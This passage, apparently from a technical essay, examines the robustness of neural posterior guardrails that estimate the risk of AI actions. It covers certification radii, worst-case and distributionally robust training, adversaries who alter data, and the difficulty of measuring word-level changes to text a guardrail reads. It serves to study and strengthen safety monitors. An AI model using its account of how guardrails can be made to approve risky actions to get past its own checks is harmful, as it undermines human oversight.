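This certificate guarantees stability but not accuracy. If the guardrail wrongly reports a risk of 0.1% for an action whose true risk is 30%, the same calculation guarantees that it will also approve every version of the action within a distance of 1.15.

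Combining a certificate with good coverage could limit the network's error. If the network is accurate on a training query, and both its answer and the exact posterior change slowly as the query changes, it must also be fairly accurate on nearby queries. This would extend the training guarantee to queries with zero weight, but only within a short distance. With twenty inputs, a grid of ten values per input has 10²⁰ points, so an untried action may be far from every query the designer can practically include.

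### Worst-case training

Worst-case training replaces each observation with the version inside the radius that gives the highest loss:

minimize the average of [the largest −ln q(θ|x′) with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r]

Gloeckler and colleagues point out that this changes the answer the network learns. The answer approaches the posterior for a world in which an adversary alters the data, instead of the original posterior.

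For example, suppose an adversary always changes one tail to a head, if there is one, before reporting three tosses of the coin. A report of three heads then means the coin landed heads two or three times. This has a probability of 50% for a fair coin and 89.6% for a biased one, so the posterior probability of a biased coin is 17%, not 31%. That is correct if the adversary exists, but a network trained on such reports understates the probability by 14 percentage points when nobody has altered the tosses.

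*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes training on attacked examples as the most effective defence in practice, but warns that the true worst case is hard to find for deep networks and that these methods typically can't guarantee performance outside the training samples. Djilani and colleagues adapted the method to prior-fitted networks by adding attacked rows, with their correct labels, to the context. This raised accuracy under attack on the credit task from 9.9% to as much as 41.2%, still far below the 81.5% of an STG network trained against attacks.

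In *Conservative neural posterior estimation via distributionally robust training*, Laplante, Hikida and colleagues (2026) train the network to minimize the worst loss over all data distributions within a set distance of the simulated one. This made posteriors less overconfident when simulations were scarce. They aimed to reduce overfitting, so better calibration in those tests doesn't show that the method resists an adversary who targets individual queries.

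A guarantee also covers only the kind of change it assumes. *Robust Simulation Based Inference Through Robust Optimal Transport* (2026) distinguishes an adversary who slightly alters every data point from one limited in total variation, a measure that allows large changes to a small share of the data. *Amortised and provably-robust simulation-based inference* (2026) proves that posteriors built from a learned likelihood are, under mild assumptions, not robust to outliers, and that its own method is. That method replaces the ordinary Bayesian posterior with a generalized one, so its guarantee doesn't mean that the answer matches the ordinary posterior.

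It is also unclear how to measure the size of a change to the text that a natural-language guardrail reads. Replacing "closed" with "open" in a description of a safety valve changes one word but may turn a safe action into a dangerous one. Paraphrasing the whole description may leave the posterior unchanged. A certificate based on the number of altered words would therefore require similar answers to the two valve descriptions, which should get different ones, but would allow different answers to the two paraphrases.
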